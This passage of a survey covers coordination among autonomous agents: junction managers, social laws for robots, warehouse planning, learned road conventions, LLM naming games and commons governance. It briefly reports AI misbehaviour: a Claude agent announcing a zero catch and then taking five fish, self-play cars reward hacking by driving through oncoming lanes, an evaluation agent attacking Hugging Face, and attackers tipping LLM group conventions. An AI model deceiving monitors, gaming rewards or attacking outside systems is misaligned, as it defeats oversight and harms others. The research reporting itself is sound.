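Cars can also coordinate without equipment at the junction. With a *virtual traffic light*, the approaching cars choose one of themselves by radio to act as the signal. That car stops, shows drivers in the cross traffic a green light on their dashboards, and later hands the role to another car. In an older scheme that Dresner and Stone describe, each point where paths cross has a token, and a car may enter once it holds all the tokens it needs. A car can't reserve a token for a future moment, though, so it may have to slow down for a conflict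 that would have cleared before it arrived.

*Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a system in which cars settle priority entirely among themselves. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that such a system achieves many of the benefits of a manager at junctions with low to moderate traffic. The restriction to lighter traffic makes sense because the number of pairs of cars that might conflict rises quickly, from 3 among 3 cars to 190 among 20. A manager only has to deal with the 20 cars, and it holds the only authoritative list of bookings.

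### Social laws

A manager has to decide about every car. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, asked how much a designer could instead settle before the agents start moving. Their example was a building with about 100 robots programmed by different people, none of whom could foresee every encounter. If the robots took each conflict to a supervisor, the supervisor might be overwhelmed, as Waymo's remote staff were during the San Francisco blackout. But if every robot keeps to the right, none will meet another head-on, so they don't need a supervisor to prevent those conflicts.

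A *social law* is a list of actions, each with the conditions under which it is forbidden. The designer names the *focal states* that agents may need to reach, such as standing at a particular shelf. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state always has a lawful plan that will get it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A law can fail this test by forbidding too little, so that other agents can get in the way, or by forbidding so much that the agent no longer has the moves it needs.

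In Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplest example, all robots follow one winding loop around a square grid. They move down the grid, going right along odd rows and left along even rows, then return up the rightmost column. Every robot moves one cell at each step, so their spacing along the loop never changes and they can't collide, even if they have no sensors. But on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the loop is 10,000 cells long, so a robot needs 9,999 moves to reach the cell just behind it.

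Their second law is for robots that can detect others in neighbouring cells. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with special rules for movement within the blocks between them. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and in a tie the robot moving along a column does. On a grid n cells wide, a trip that would take t steps on an empty floor takes at most about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes at most about three times as long.

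Simply telling robots to give way to the right soon leads to deadlock, as at the simulated German junction in the experiment with light displays. The second law's guarantee holds only for sparse traffic, with a number of robots on the order of √n, or around 10 robots for the 10,000 cells of the 100-by-100 grid. A stricter law lets the number grow in proportion to n, but it must stay below n, which on this grid means less than one robot for every 100 cells.

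Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a good law for any given setting is *NP-complete*. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of states. The problem is hard because prohibitions interact. One action may work reliably only if the law forbids a second action, while another plan depends on that second action. A designer who adds prohibitions one at a time can therefore reach a dead end.

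A computer can find a useful law efficiently in some cases. One is when only a few actions and laws affect each state, there are few focal states, and short, predictable plans connect them. Another is when each agent consists of separate parts, such as its position and its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. A designer also needs to solve the problem only once, so a computation that takes a week may be acceptable, while a junction manager has only a fraction of a second.

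In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for useful laws with as few constraints as possible, so that an agent whose goals or abilities change can adopt a new plan without disturbing the others.

All this assumes that the agents obey the rules. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that if each agent has a different designer, following some laws may be irrational. Keeping right is in a robot's own interest when the others do it, but a robot on the winding loop would gain by cutting across an empty row. Shoham and Tennenholtz also left open whether agents could arrive at a law by trial and error, a question that later work on learned conventions addresses.

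### Warehouse robots

Warehouses suit central scheduling because one company owns all the robots and controls the floor they move on. *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* (Francis, 2025) reports that Amazon had deployed its millionth robot by July 2025. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that Amazon's head of robotics, Scott Dresser, put the fleet at more than a million in October 2026. Most of the robots move goods, for example by carrying whole shelves to workers, and only a few thousand are arms that pick up products or parcels. The robots are spread over many buildings, so no scheduler has to direct a million at once.

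Amazon expected a new AI model called DeepFleet to make its robots' travel 10% more efficient. The technical paper *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes four versions of the model, trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots. It tests how well they predict what the fleet will do, but doesn't show that journeys got shorter.

Even when one computer controls every robot, finding the best set of paths for many robots takes too long, so planners use approximate methods. In *prioritised planning*, the computer ranks the robots and plans a path for the first, then plans the second robot's path around the first's, the third's around both, and so on. The result depends heavily on the ranking. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose the ranking.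 In simulated warehouses, their planner completed on average 25% more tasks than one that used random rankings. The network had learned to favour robots in congested areas, which cleared the way for others.

A simpler method decides only the next step for each robot. If a second robot is in the way, it temporarily takes on the first robot's priority so that it can move others out of its own way. This method can handle thousands of robots in real time, but it doesn't look ahead, and the robots complete fewer tasks. According to Zheng and colleagues, the winner of a 2023 robot-planning competition combined the two approaches by making a quick plan one step at a time and then improving it with a wider search.

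In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to adapt a general planner to one site. Their simulated floor, modelled on a real warehouse, has 100 robots on 691 free cells, or about one robot for every seven cells. This is far denser than the traffic covered by Shoham and Tennenholtz's guarantees. Six agents each had 100 scored attempts to improve the planner's code. The original planner completed 1.23 tasks per time step, and the agents' best versions completed between 1.50 and 1.97.

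Three of the agents independently found the same bottleneck. About two thirds of the free cells lie in corridors one robot wide, where a robot that stops to load blocks the robots behind it. The agents made the planner give robots leaving a corridor priority over those entering it, and avoid sending robots to cells behind an occupied one. These two rules accounted for 28–67% of the improvement in the three cases. The first is an explicit rule for the narrow crossing discussed at the start, and a version of it could help robotaxis that meet in a dead-end street.

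The improvements mostly carried over to a different layout and to a larger fleet, but not to a different mix of tasks. When outgoing goods rose from half of all tasks to 80%, four of the six versions were only 3–10% better than the original planner, and the other two were 6% worse. Some versions also needed more than 100 times as much computation. Tang and colleagues haven't yet tested any of them on physical robots.

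### What a centre costs

A central scheduler can turn one fault into many. Dresner and Stone tested this by making one car stop suddenly in the middle of their simulated junction. Cars with bookings ignore apparent near misses because the manager arranges close passes deliberately, so they kept driving into the wreck for as long as the manager kept granting bookings. The table gives the average number of cars that crashed within a minute, including the first.

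| Manager's response | 3 lanes in each direction | 6 lanes in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Grants no more bookings | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also warns all cars by radio | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The safeguards work very well in the simulation, but only once the manager detects the crash. When it detected the crash five seconds late, the results were about as bad as if no car had received the warning. If the manager broke down completely, no car would get a booking, so the cars would stop safely but block the road, as some Waymos did while they waited for answers in the blackout.

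A central scheduler also depends on messages. In Dresner and Stone's system, a lost message can't cause a collision, because cars don't enter without a confirmation. But every refused car tries again, and the manager has to simulate each attempt, so they made it ignore repeated requests for up to half a second. A finer grid uses space better only up to a point, while the computation grows with the square of the number of tiles along each side.

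A central scheduler can get some of the information it needs only from the agents, who may have reasons to lie. An ambulance gets priority by marking its request as an emergency, and any car could do the same unless the system checks a secret key. Other facts aren't known to anyone in time to plan for them. In early 2025, Amazon's Vulcan picking arms couldn't plan a way to handle about 19% of requests and passed them to people, according to Huxiu. The shelves then had to make extra trips that hadn't been scheduled.

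Finally, a centre can contradict another mechanism that is already working. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide above Überlingen in southern Germany. Devices on the planes had coordinated by radio and issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. A controller in Zurich, who could not see those instructions, told the Russian crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their device, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either mechanism alone would probably have kept the planes apart. International rules now require pilots to follow the device if a controller contradicts it.

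## Conventions that learning agents develop

A designer who writes a social law has to solve the coordination problem before the agents meet. Learning agents can sometimes solve it themselves, without a central controller or a view of the whole population, if each keeps adjusting to what it has encountered so far. But the convention they reach may be poor, and outsiders may not know it.

### How one option takes over

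Suppose 100 drivers use a narrow bridge on a hill where no custom exists yet. Each driver follows either the uphill rule, where the car going uphill goes first, or the downhill rule, where the car going downhill does. Two drivers with the same rule cross without trouble, but if their rules differ, they both go or both wait. The uphill rule is better because a car is hard to restart on a slope. Say each driver gains 3 on average when both use the uphill rule, 2 when both use the downhill rule, and 0 when they differ.

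Each driver first chooses by tossing a coin, and 55 of them happen to pick downhill. A split at least this uneven occurs more than a third of the time. In each round, every driver meets three others at random and then adopts whichever rule would have earned more against those three. In effect, each driver copies the majority of the three. For example, a driver who meets two downhill drivers and one uphill driver would have gained 4 with the downhill rule and 3 with the uphill rule, so he picks downhill.

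If a share x of the drivers use the downhill rule, the chance that at least two of three random partners use it is 3x² − 2x³. This is the expected share in the next round.

| Round | Share using the downhill rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 8 | 99.9% |

The lead grows because an option with 55% support wins slightly more than 55% of small samples, and the advantage compounds. Everyone ends up earning 2 instead of 3, and nobody can gain by switching alone. If 55 drivers had started with the uphill rule, that rule would have won instead. The outcome is partly due to limited information. The uphill rule earns more whenever more than 40% of the other drivers use it, so drivers who could see the whole population would have chosen it at the start.

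The economist Peyton Young showed in 1993 that when agents in a process like this occasionally make mistakes, a run of mistakes can shift the population from one convention to another. If mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time, over the very long run, in the convention that is hardest to overturn, which may not be the one that benefits the agents most. For example, suppose drivers who merge at speed gain 4 if both do it and 0 if only one does, while a driver who slows down first always gains 3. Merging at speed is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the others do it. Mistakes by just over a quarter of the drivers can therefore end the convention of merging at speed, but it takes mistakes by three quarters of them to establish it.

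Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, whose social laws for robots appeared in the previous section, later studied agents that know even less. Each agent doesn't know the rules of the game and remembers only its own recent payoffs. It switches to another action if that action has earned it more in total. Populations of these agents also settle on conventions in simple coordination games.

### Road rules in a small simulation

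In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) looked for conventions among simulated cars. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. A car received 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky movement and slow progress. All the cars ran the same neural network, so they learned by self-play, driving among copies of themselves. Each car had a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 metres, and the researchers could blank out some of its rays at random to imitate poor visibility.

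They report seven behaviours that resemble human road rules. The environment already contained part of what the cars needed for most of them.

| Behaviour | Result | What the environment supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying traffic signals | Fewer violations with more cars and more sensor noise | Signals and a fixed path for each car |
| Keeping to lanes | Cars drove on the right | A starting path along the middle of the road |
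| First come, first served | Cars respected it 85% of the time | A fixed path for each car |
| Signalling to the car behind | Signals matched the car's heading more closely as noise increased | A channel for one-bit messages and a fixed path |
| Fast lanes | Faster cars gathered on the right | A one-way road and cars with different top speeds |
| Safe following distance | 98.5% kept it, compared with 99.6% in recorded human driving | Nothing specific to this behaviour |
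| Care near crosswalks | Most cars left enough room to stop | Pedestrians, a penalty for hitting them and a fixed path |

The cars learned to obey traffic signals that were already there, which acted like the common device in a correlated equilibrium. They had to learn what the signals meant, because each signal reached them only as a number with three possible values. After training, Pal and colleagues had to inspect the cars' behaviour to work out which value had come to mean "stop".

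The lanes are better evidence of emergent coordination. The cars could choose how far to deviate from the middle of the road, and no reward favoured either side. When there were few cars, they circled the junction as if it were a roundabout. With eight cars, they formed two lanes, both on the right-hand side.

Whether the cars developed shared rules depended mainly on traffic density and sensor noise. A car alone at a junction gains nothing by stopping at a red light, and a car that can see all the others clearly can drive through gaps in the traffic. A shared rule helps a car that sees poorly because it makes the other cars predictable. Cars with 25% or 50% of their laser rays missing kept to their lanes more consistently than cars with perfect sensors, but cars with 75% missing no longer learned well.

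Such conventions can be arbitrary, as the fast lanes show. In countries that drive on the right, slower traffic normally keeps right and faster cars overtake on the left. The simulated cars did the reverse, which worked well among them but could be dangerous if one joined a real motorway.

### Self-play with billions of kilometres of driving

Apple researchers took the same approach much further with a simulator called GIGAFLOW. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) report that their agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The training used no recordings of human drivers. One fairly small network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world.

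The agents learned to take turns when merging, to get through crowded roundabouts and to clear occasional gridlock. In one test, road closures forced three streams of traffic into one without signals. Early in training, only cars turning right got through, but by the end all the cars got through reliably.

GIGAFLOW can't show whether agents would keep to lanes or obey signals unprompted, because it rewarded them for staying centred and aligned in their lane and penalised them for running red lights and stop signs. The agents had to work out for themselves how to merge, yield and get past each other.

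The researchers gave each agent its own random weights on these rewards. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No agent could see another's weights, so each had to cope with neighbours it could not predict. This probably helped the agents later, when they drove among unfamiliar cars.

On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city traffic, the trained policy scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with about 92 for the best earlier planner. On a benchmark made from Waymo recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of these collisions both avoidable and its fault. The other cars in these tests follow simple driving rules or recorded routes. In GIGAFLOW itself, the agents averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but every driver there was a copy of the same network and put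 safety first, so that figure measures how well the copies coordinate with each other.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Intuition, reports a slightly higher score of 94.19 on the same nuPlan test. It also reports 70.87 on InterPlan, a harder benchmark with construction sites, accidents and jaywalkers, where the best earlier planner scored 63.66. Its agents stayed safe in these scenes but were often slow to get through them.

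Wu and colleagues worried that a network that trains only with copies of itself would settle into overly symmetrical habits, so they added cars that follow hand-written rules and used randomised rewards like Apple's. Each map stores the legal direction of every lane, and the reward penalises driving the wrong way, so the agents learned to read the local convention from the map. Wu and colleagues describe the agents' left-hand driving in Singapore as emergent because they did it without special instruction, but the agents didn't have to agree on a convention among themselves.

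Other projects extended self-play to new settings. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together but gives each type its own way of moving and its own rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) replaces the usual list of nearby objects with camera-like images, which are closer to the input a real car gets.

A less successful project shows more clearly what self-play produces when the rewards omit a rule. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Apple's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a real car. They gave no reward for respecting the lines where a side road meets a main road. They then set up 63 encounters in which a car on the main road and a car behind such a line would collide if neither reacted.

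There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, whereas a person driving there would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the lines that tell human drivers who goes first from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter. The cars had found a reliable way to settle priority that made no visible use of those lines.

The same policy did badly among unfamiliar cars in CARLA, a driving simulator with its own rule-based traffic. It scored 29 out of 100 on the standard test routes, where Apple's policy scored 93. Many of the errors were unrelated to conventions. Some were cases of *reward hacking*, in which a program earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, the penalty for running a red light applied only to the lane entering the junction, so some cars avoided the penalty by driving through the oncoming lane.

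Other failures do look like a mismatch of expectations. Sometimes a car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both stopped and did nothing to resolve the standoff. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policy relied too heavily on cooperation from others. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of Apple's, so more training and larger networks might fix some of these problems. But these changes would not necessarily teach a car to respect a priority line that the other cars in training ignore.

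### Naming games among language models

Language-model agents can form conventions without further training, because they can read a record of past meetings and adjust their choices. Researchers usually test this with the *naming game*, in which two agents meet, each chooses a name, and they succeed if the names match. In a standard mathematical version, one agent says a name and the other listens. If the listener already knows the name, both agents forget all their other names; otherwise, the listener adds it to its list.

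Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five meetings. Its instructions neither mentioned a population nor offered a reward for agreement across the group. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every meeting so that agents could not coordinate by picking the first one.

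Every group agreed on a single letter. Groups using three of the four models did so by about round 15, where a round has enough meetings for each agent to take part on average. Groups using the fourth, the older Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even where a single agent had no significant preference. An experiment with Llama 3.1 traced this effect by reducing the choice to Q and M. Agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. After a success, agents nearly always kept their letter, and after a failure they nearly always switched to their partner's.

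The difference appeared in the third meeting, among agents that had failed twice. These agents switched to M 85% of the time when their partner had most recently played M, but switched to Q only 45% of the time when their partner had most recently played Q. Across the most likely histories, M's share rose to 56%. At the bridge, a lead of about that size was enough for one rule to take over. Testing agents individually would have missed this bias, because it appears only once agents have a history.

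The researchers then introduced a *committed minority*, agents that always play a different letter, into groups that had already agreed. In experiments with people, such a minority overturns a convention when it makes up about 25% of the group. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. A minority needed fewer members to replace a letter that the model's groups rarely settled on. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter even without committed agents.

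An attacker who controls a few agents could therefore change the habits of a large group. But the number needed is hard to predict for a new setting because real agents don't meet at random. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites earlier work in which the critical number depended on how group encounters were structured.

### Are the models just repeating what they have read?

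Language models' training data covers coordination games, including experiments like this one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may just be reproducing results from that data. They gave the game's instructions to fourteen models. Most of the models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code makes agents keep the last name that matched, which makes further matches more likely.

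*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that keeping a successful name produces agreement only within a pair. Different pairs succeed with different names, so agents that all stuck to their first success would never agree as a group. When questioned, the models also answered as if they were playing against one partner, so they could hardly have been following a script for a whole population. Nor would reproducing a known ending explain why a model abandons an established name when a minority appears using another.

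The reply is convincing about how the group reaches agreement, but prior knowledge could still make agreement easier. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) suggests that it does, based on a larger test of a similar game with twelve freely downloadable models. Conventions formed with hardly any negotiation because agents running the same model tended to favour the same names from the start. These agents all saw the list of names in the same order.

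When each agent got its list in its own random order, seven of eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. This does not undermine the result from Flint Ashery's team, which had shuffled its lists from the beginning. But it means that copies of a model can skip much of the process of reaching agreement by starting from a shared focal point.

Of the social behaviours Bin Tareaf tested, only convention formation held up well when irrelevant details changed. Even so, one model stopped forming conventions when its character description came as a table instead of a sentence.

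The number of agents matters too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history of five meetings. These probabilities let them simulate very large groups with little compute, and the results closely matched games with the actual models.

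Interaction sometimes strengthened a single agent's preference, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it. When Llama agents chose between "straight" and "gay", individual agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Once a group was large enough, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer therefore can't safely predict a larger group's behavior from tests on a smaller one.

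### When strangers meet

Each group in that study contained copies of a single model. When the words were "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. Agents within each group would coordinate perfectly with each other, but a Qwen agent and a GPT-4o agent from these groups would fail to coordinate when they first met.

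The main weakness of conventions that agents learn together is that they may not work with other agents. Self-play rewards any convention that works among the agents in training, so two separate runs can produce two excellent sets of agents that can't work with each other. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of training agents to succeed with an unfamiliar partner on the first attempt.

In a simple game, two players each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers look alike and pay 1, and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time, but agents from separate training runs will usually have settled on different levers. If each run picks one of the nine at random, the agents match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would do much better with the tenth lever, because it is the only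 one that stands out.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduces a training method that finds this solution. During training, it randomly relabels interchangeable elements of the game for one partner. An agent that has learned to pull the third lever is then paired with a copy for which "third" might mean any of the nine. Suppose an agent pulls one of the nine with probability w and the tenth with probability 1 − w. Its expected payoff is w²/9 + 0.9(1 − w)², which is highest when w is 0. The agent therefore learns to pull the tenth lever, which pays slightly less but which a stranger would also choose.

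The same method could prevent cars from learning to pass each other on an arbitrary side. If a car trains half the time with partners whose world is a mirror image of its own, the rule "always go right" fails in half its meetings. The car would do better to slow down and respond to how the other car moves. On a public road, though, discarding the convention of driving on the right would be a mistake, because drivers already share it.

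The researchers tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained together could easily invent a private code in which, for example, a hint about red cards means "discard your oldest card". Agents trained with other-play could play well with unfamiliar programs and with people. But the method requires a list of what is interchangeable, which is easy to write for card colours and much harder for a city street.

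Other-play also can't always choose between equally good solutions. Suppose two players each pull one of two identical levers, twice, and match the first time. They could both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan works if both players follow it, and relabelling the levers doesn't change it, but a player who repeats will fail with one who switches. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that other-play falls short of the optimum because of ties like this. They added a tie-breaking step and proved that the resulting method is optimal for the problem as they had formally defined it. But the step is an arbitrary convention that both sides must share, so they concluded that the definition doesn't capture the purpose of zero-shot coordination.

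Other-play works when the game contains a safe option that stands out. When one of two identical agents has to go first, as at the collapsing bridge in the first section, they need to either choose randomly or follow a convention they already share.

A new self-driving car can learn the existing convention from examples of how people drive. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving this takes. They first trained a network to imitate a small sample of recorded drivers. They then trained a second network by self-play on about 60 years of simulated driving, and penalized it for behaving differently from the imitator. Its only other rewards were for reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

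The table gives the share of 10,000 test scenarios that ended in a collision. In the first column of results, one car drives among recordings of real traffic, and the figure includes only collisions that car caused. In the second, all the cars are copies of that car.

| Training | Collisions caused among recorded people | All collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 1.0% |
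| Self-play and 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation with 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training reduced the number of collisions a car caused by two thirds, and adding much more data helped little. Cars trained by self-play alone tended to squeeze through narrow gaps, while those also trained on human data more often waited for others to pass. Cars trained only to imitate humans did worse even with far more data, probably because they had little practice getting out of unfamiliar situations.

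The recorded drivers in this test can't react, so they never yield to the car or take advantage of it. The cars with half an hour of human data also left the road more often than those without it (1.4% versus 0.6%). Still, the result suggests that a car that has already learned to drive needs only a small sample of local custom.

*SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar method with a much larger model of human driving. Wu and colleagues compared it with *TerraZero*, which uses no recordings of human driving, on a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. The two scored nearly the same for cars, at 0.741 and 0.740, but SPACeR scored higher for pedestrians and cyclists, at 0.729 to 0.688. Designers can express most of what a car should do in traffic as rewards and penalties, but it may be easier to copy pedestrians' habits than to specify them.

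Copying how people drive could also help driverless cars from rival companies coordinate, because they would start from the same habits. Cornelisse and colleagues tested their cars with copies of the same cars, recorded human drivers and simple rule-based drivers, but not with cars from a separate training run.

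## Norms, sanctions and institutions for open populations of agents

A convention such as keeping right needs no enforcement, because a driver who breaks it alone is likely to crash. But some rules require agents to forgo a benefit. An agent can know such a rule, expect everyone else to follow it, and still gain by breaking it.

### A lake with 100 users

A *commons* is a resource that many agents can use, where each agent's use leaves less for the others. Suppose 100 agents fish for a year in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double before the next, up to 100 tons, so together the agents can take half the stock every month without shrinking it. These growth rules come from GovSim, a simulation built to test language models (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Cooperate or Collapse*).

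Each month an agent takes either its share, which is 0.5% of the current stock, or double that. The table gives one agent's total catch for the year.

| | This agent keeps to its share | This agent takes double |
|---|---|---|
| **The others keep to their share** | 6.0 tons | 11.4 tons |
| **The others take double** | 0.5 tons | 1.0 tons |

In both rows, an agent gets more by taking double. If every agent reasons this way, they empty the lake in the first month and end the year with 1 ton each instead of 6. An agent that expects the others to comply has even more to gain by cheating, whereas a driver at the crossing who expected the other to follow the rule wanted to follow it too.

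Group size greatly affects how much an agent harms itself by taking too much. If only five agents shared the lake, each could take 10 tons a month, or 120 in the year. An agent that took double each month would end up with about 93 tons for the year, because it would bear a fifth of the damage. Among 100 agents, it would bear only a hundredth of the damage.

AI agents already share resources of this kind. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service with limited capacity that many people's assistants query at once. It also notes that programs competing to collect training data have knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

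### How people have kept a commons going

The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this kind of collapse the tragedy of the commons in 1968. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined communities around the world that had avoided it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that her work distinguishes *open access*, where anybody may take what they like, from a commons whose users have rules.

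Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for managing a shared resource tend to have eight features in common. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) lists most of them. The arrangements clearly define who may use the resource. The rules suit local conditions, and the people who live under them help to make them. Somebody monitors what users do. Penalties are *graduated*, meaning they start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence. Users have an accessible way to settle disputes, and higher authorities respect their right to organise. In larger systems, local groups form part of wider ones.

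These features work best among people who know each other, expect to meet again and can see what the others take. A fisherman reprimanded for a large catch has to face the same neighbours next week, and they know whom to fine if he ignores the reprimand.

An AI agent's operator can run a thousand copies of it, delete one that has a bad record, or register it again under a new name. This limits what any sanction can do. According to Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a sanction deters a selfish agent if the chance that a breach triggers a penalty, multiplied by the size of the penalty, is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. On the lake, an agent gains 5.4 tons in a year by taking double. If monitors catch one offender in five, the penalty must be at least 27 tons.

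But if an agent can abandon its name and return under a new one at a cost worth 1 ton, it will never pay a penalty larger than that, so neither certain detection nor a higher fine would stop it from taking double. The community has to make new names expensive, for example by requiring a deposit, or charge the fine to the person behind the agent.

Some agents also keep no memory between sessions, so a warning may not affect what they do later. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for a knowledge base that many agents edit, therefore uses sanctions to contain agents as well as to deter them. Its penalties start with warnings and escalate to limits on how fast an agent can act, then suspension, then a ban. Limiting an agent's speed reduces the damage it can do even if it has no record of why the limit was imposed.

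Software can record everything it does, so visibility should be the easiest condition to meet, but the records often belong to different companies. In 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, contained an autonomous attack on its systems and began to reconstruct what the attacking agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, which turned out to be the source. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) recounts that nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected, because nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the company to contact.

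Monitors also need to see what agents do, not just what they announce. In a fishing game run by Shi and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent announced a catch of zero and then took five fish.

### Language models on the lake

GovSim has the conditions under which Ostrom's features work best, but it lacks some of those features. Five agents running the same model share a resource for 12 months, see what each has taken and talk after every harvest. They can complain about an agent that takes too much but can't fine or expel it. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on a lake, a pasture and a polluted river, with five runs of each.

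Most of the models used up the resource every time, often in the first month. GPT-4o made the resource last the full year in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (47%) and GPT-4 Turbo (40%). Among the four most successful models, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more than agents that could.

Part of the problem was poor reasoning. When the researchers added a sentence telling each agent how much everyone could take without shrinking the stock, the resource lasted four months longer on average. But foresight isn't enough if an agent has different aims. When the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

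Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested newer models on a similar resource with four agents. In one version all four are equal. In the others, one agent sees what the rest have taken before it chooses. A "boss" has the same limit on its catch as everyone else, while a "king" can take everything that is left. In the last version, the king also tells the others how large the stock is, and may lie. The table gives the share of five runs in which the resource lasted all 12 rounds.

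| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who reports the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borah's game is probably easier than GovSim, so the high scores in the first column may not reflect better models. GPT-4o is in both studies, and its score rose from 53% in GovSim to 100% in Borah's game. Borah's agents split the value of whatever they leave, so an agent that takes one more unit gains 1 point and loses 0.75 of a point from its share of the remainder. In GovSim, an agent gets nothing for the fish it leaves until it catches them later.

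In the other columns, GPT-5 agents managed the resource perfectly when they were equals and destroyed it in every run with a king. All the agents in a run used the same model, so the difference came from the powers each role had.

### Who pays for punishment?

Punishing a cheat takes effort and benefits everybody else. Each agent would therefore rather leave the punishing to somebody else, which creates a second dilemma.

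In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven agents at a time over 15 rounds. Each round, agents choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and can put some into its group's pool. The pool grows by 60% and the group's members split it equally, so if all seven agents are in the same group, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it puts in. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1.

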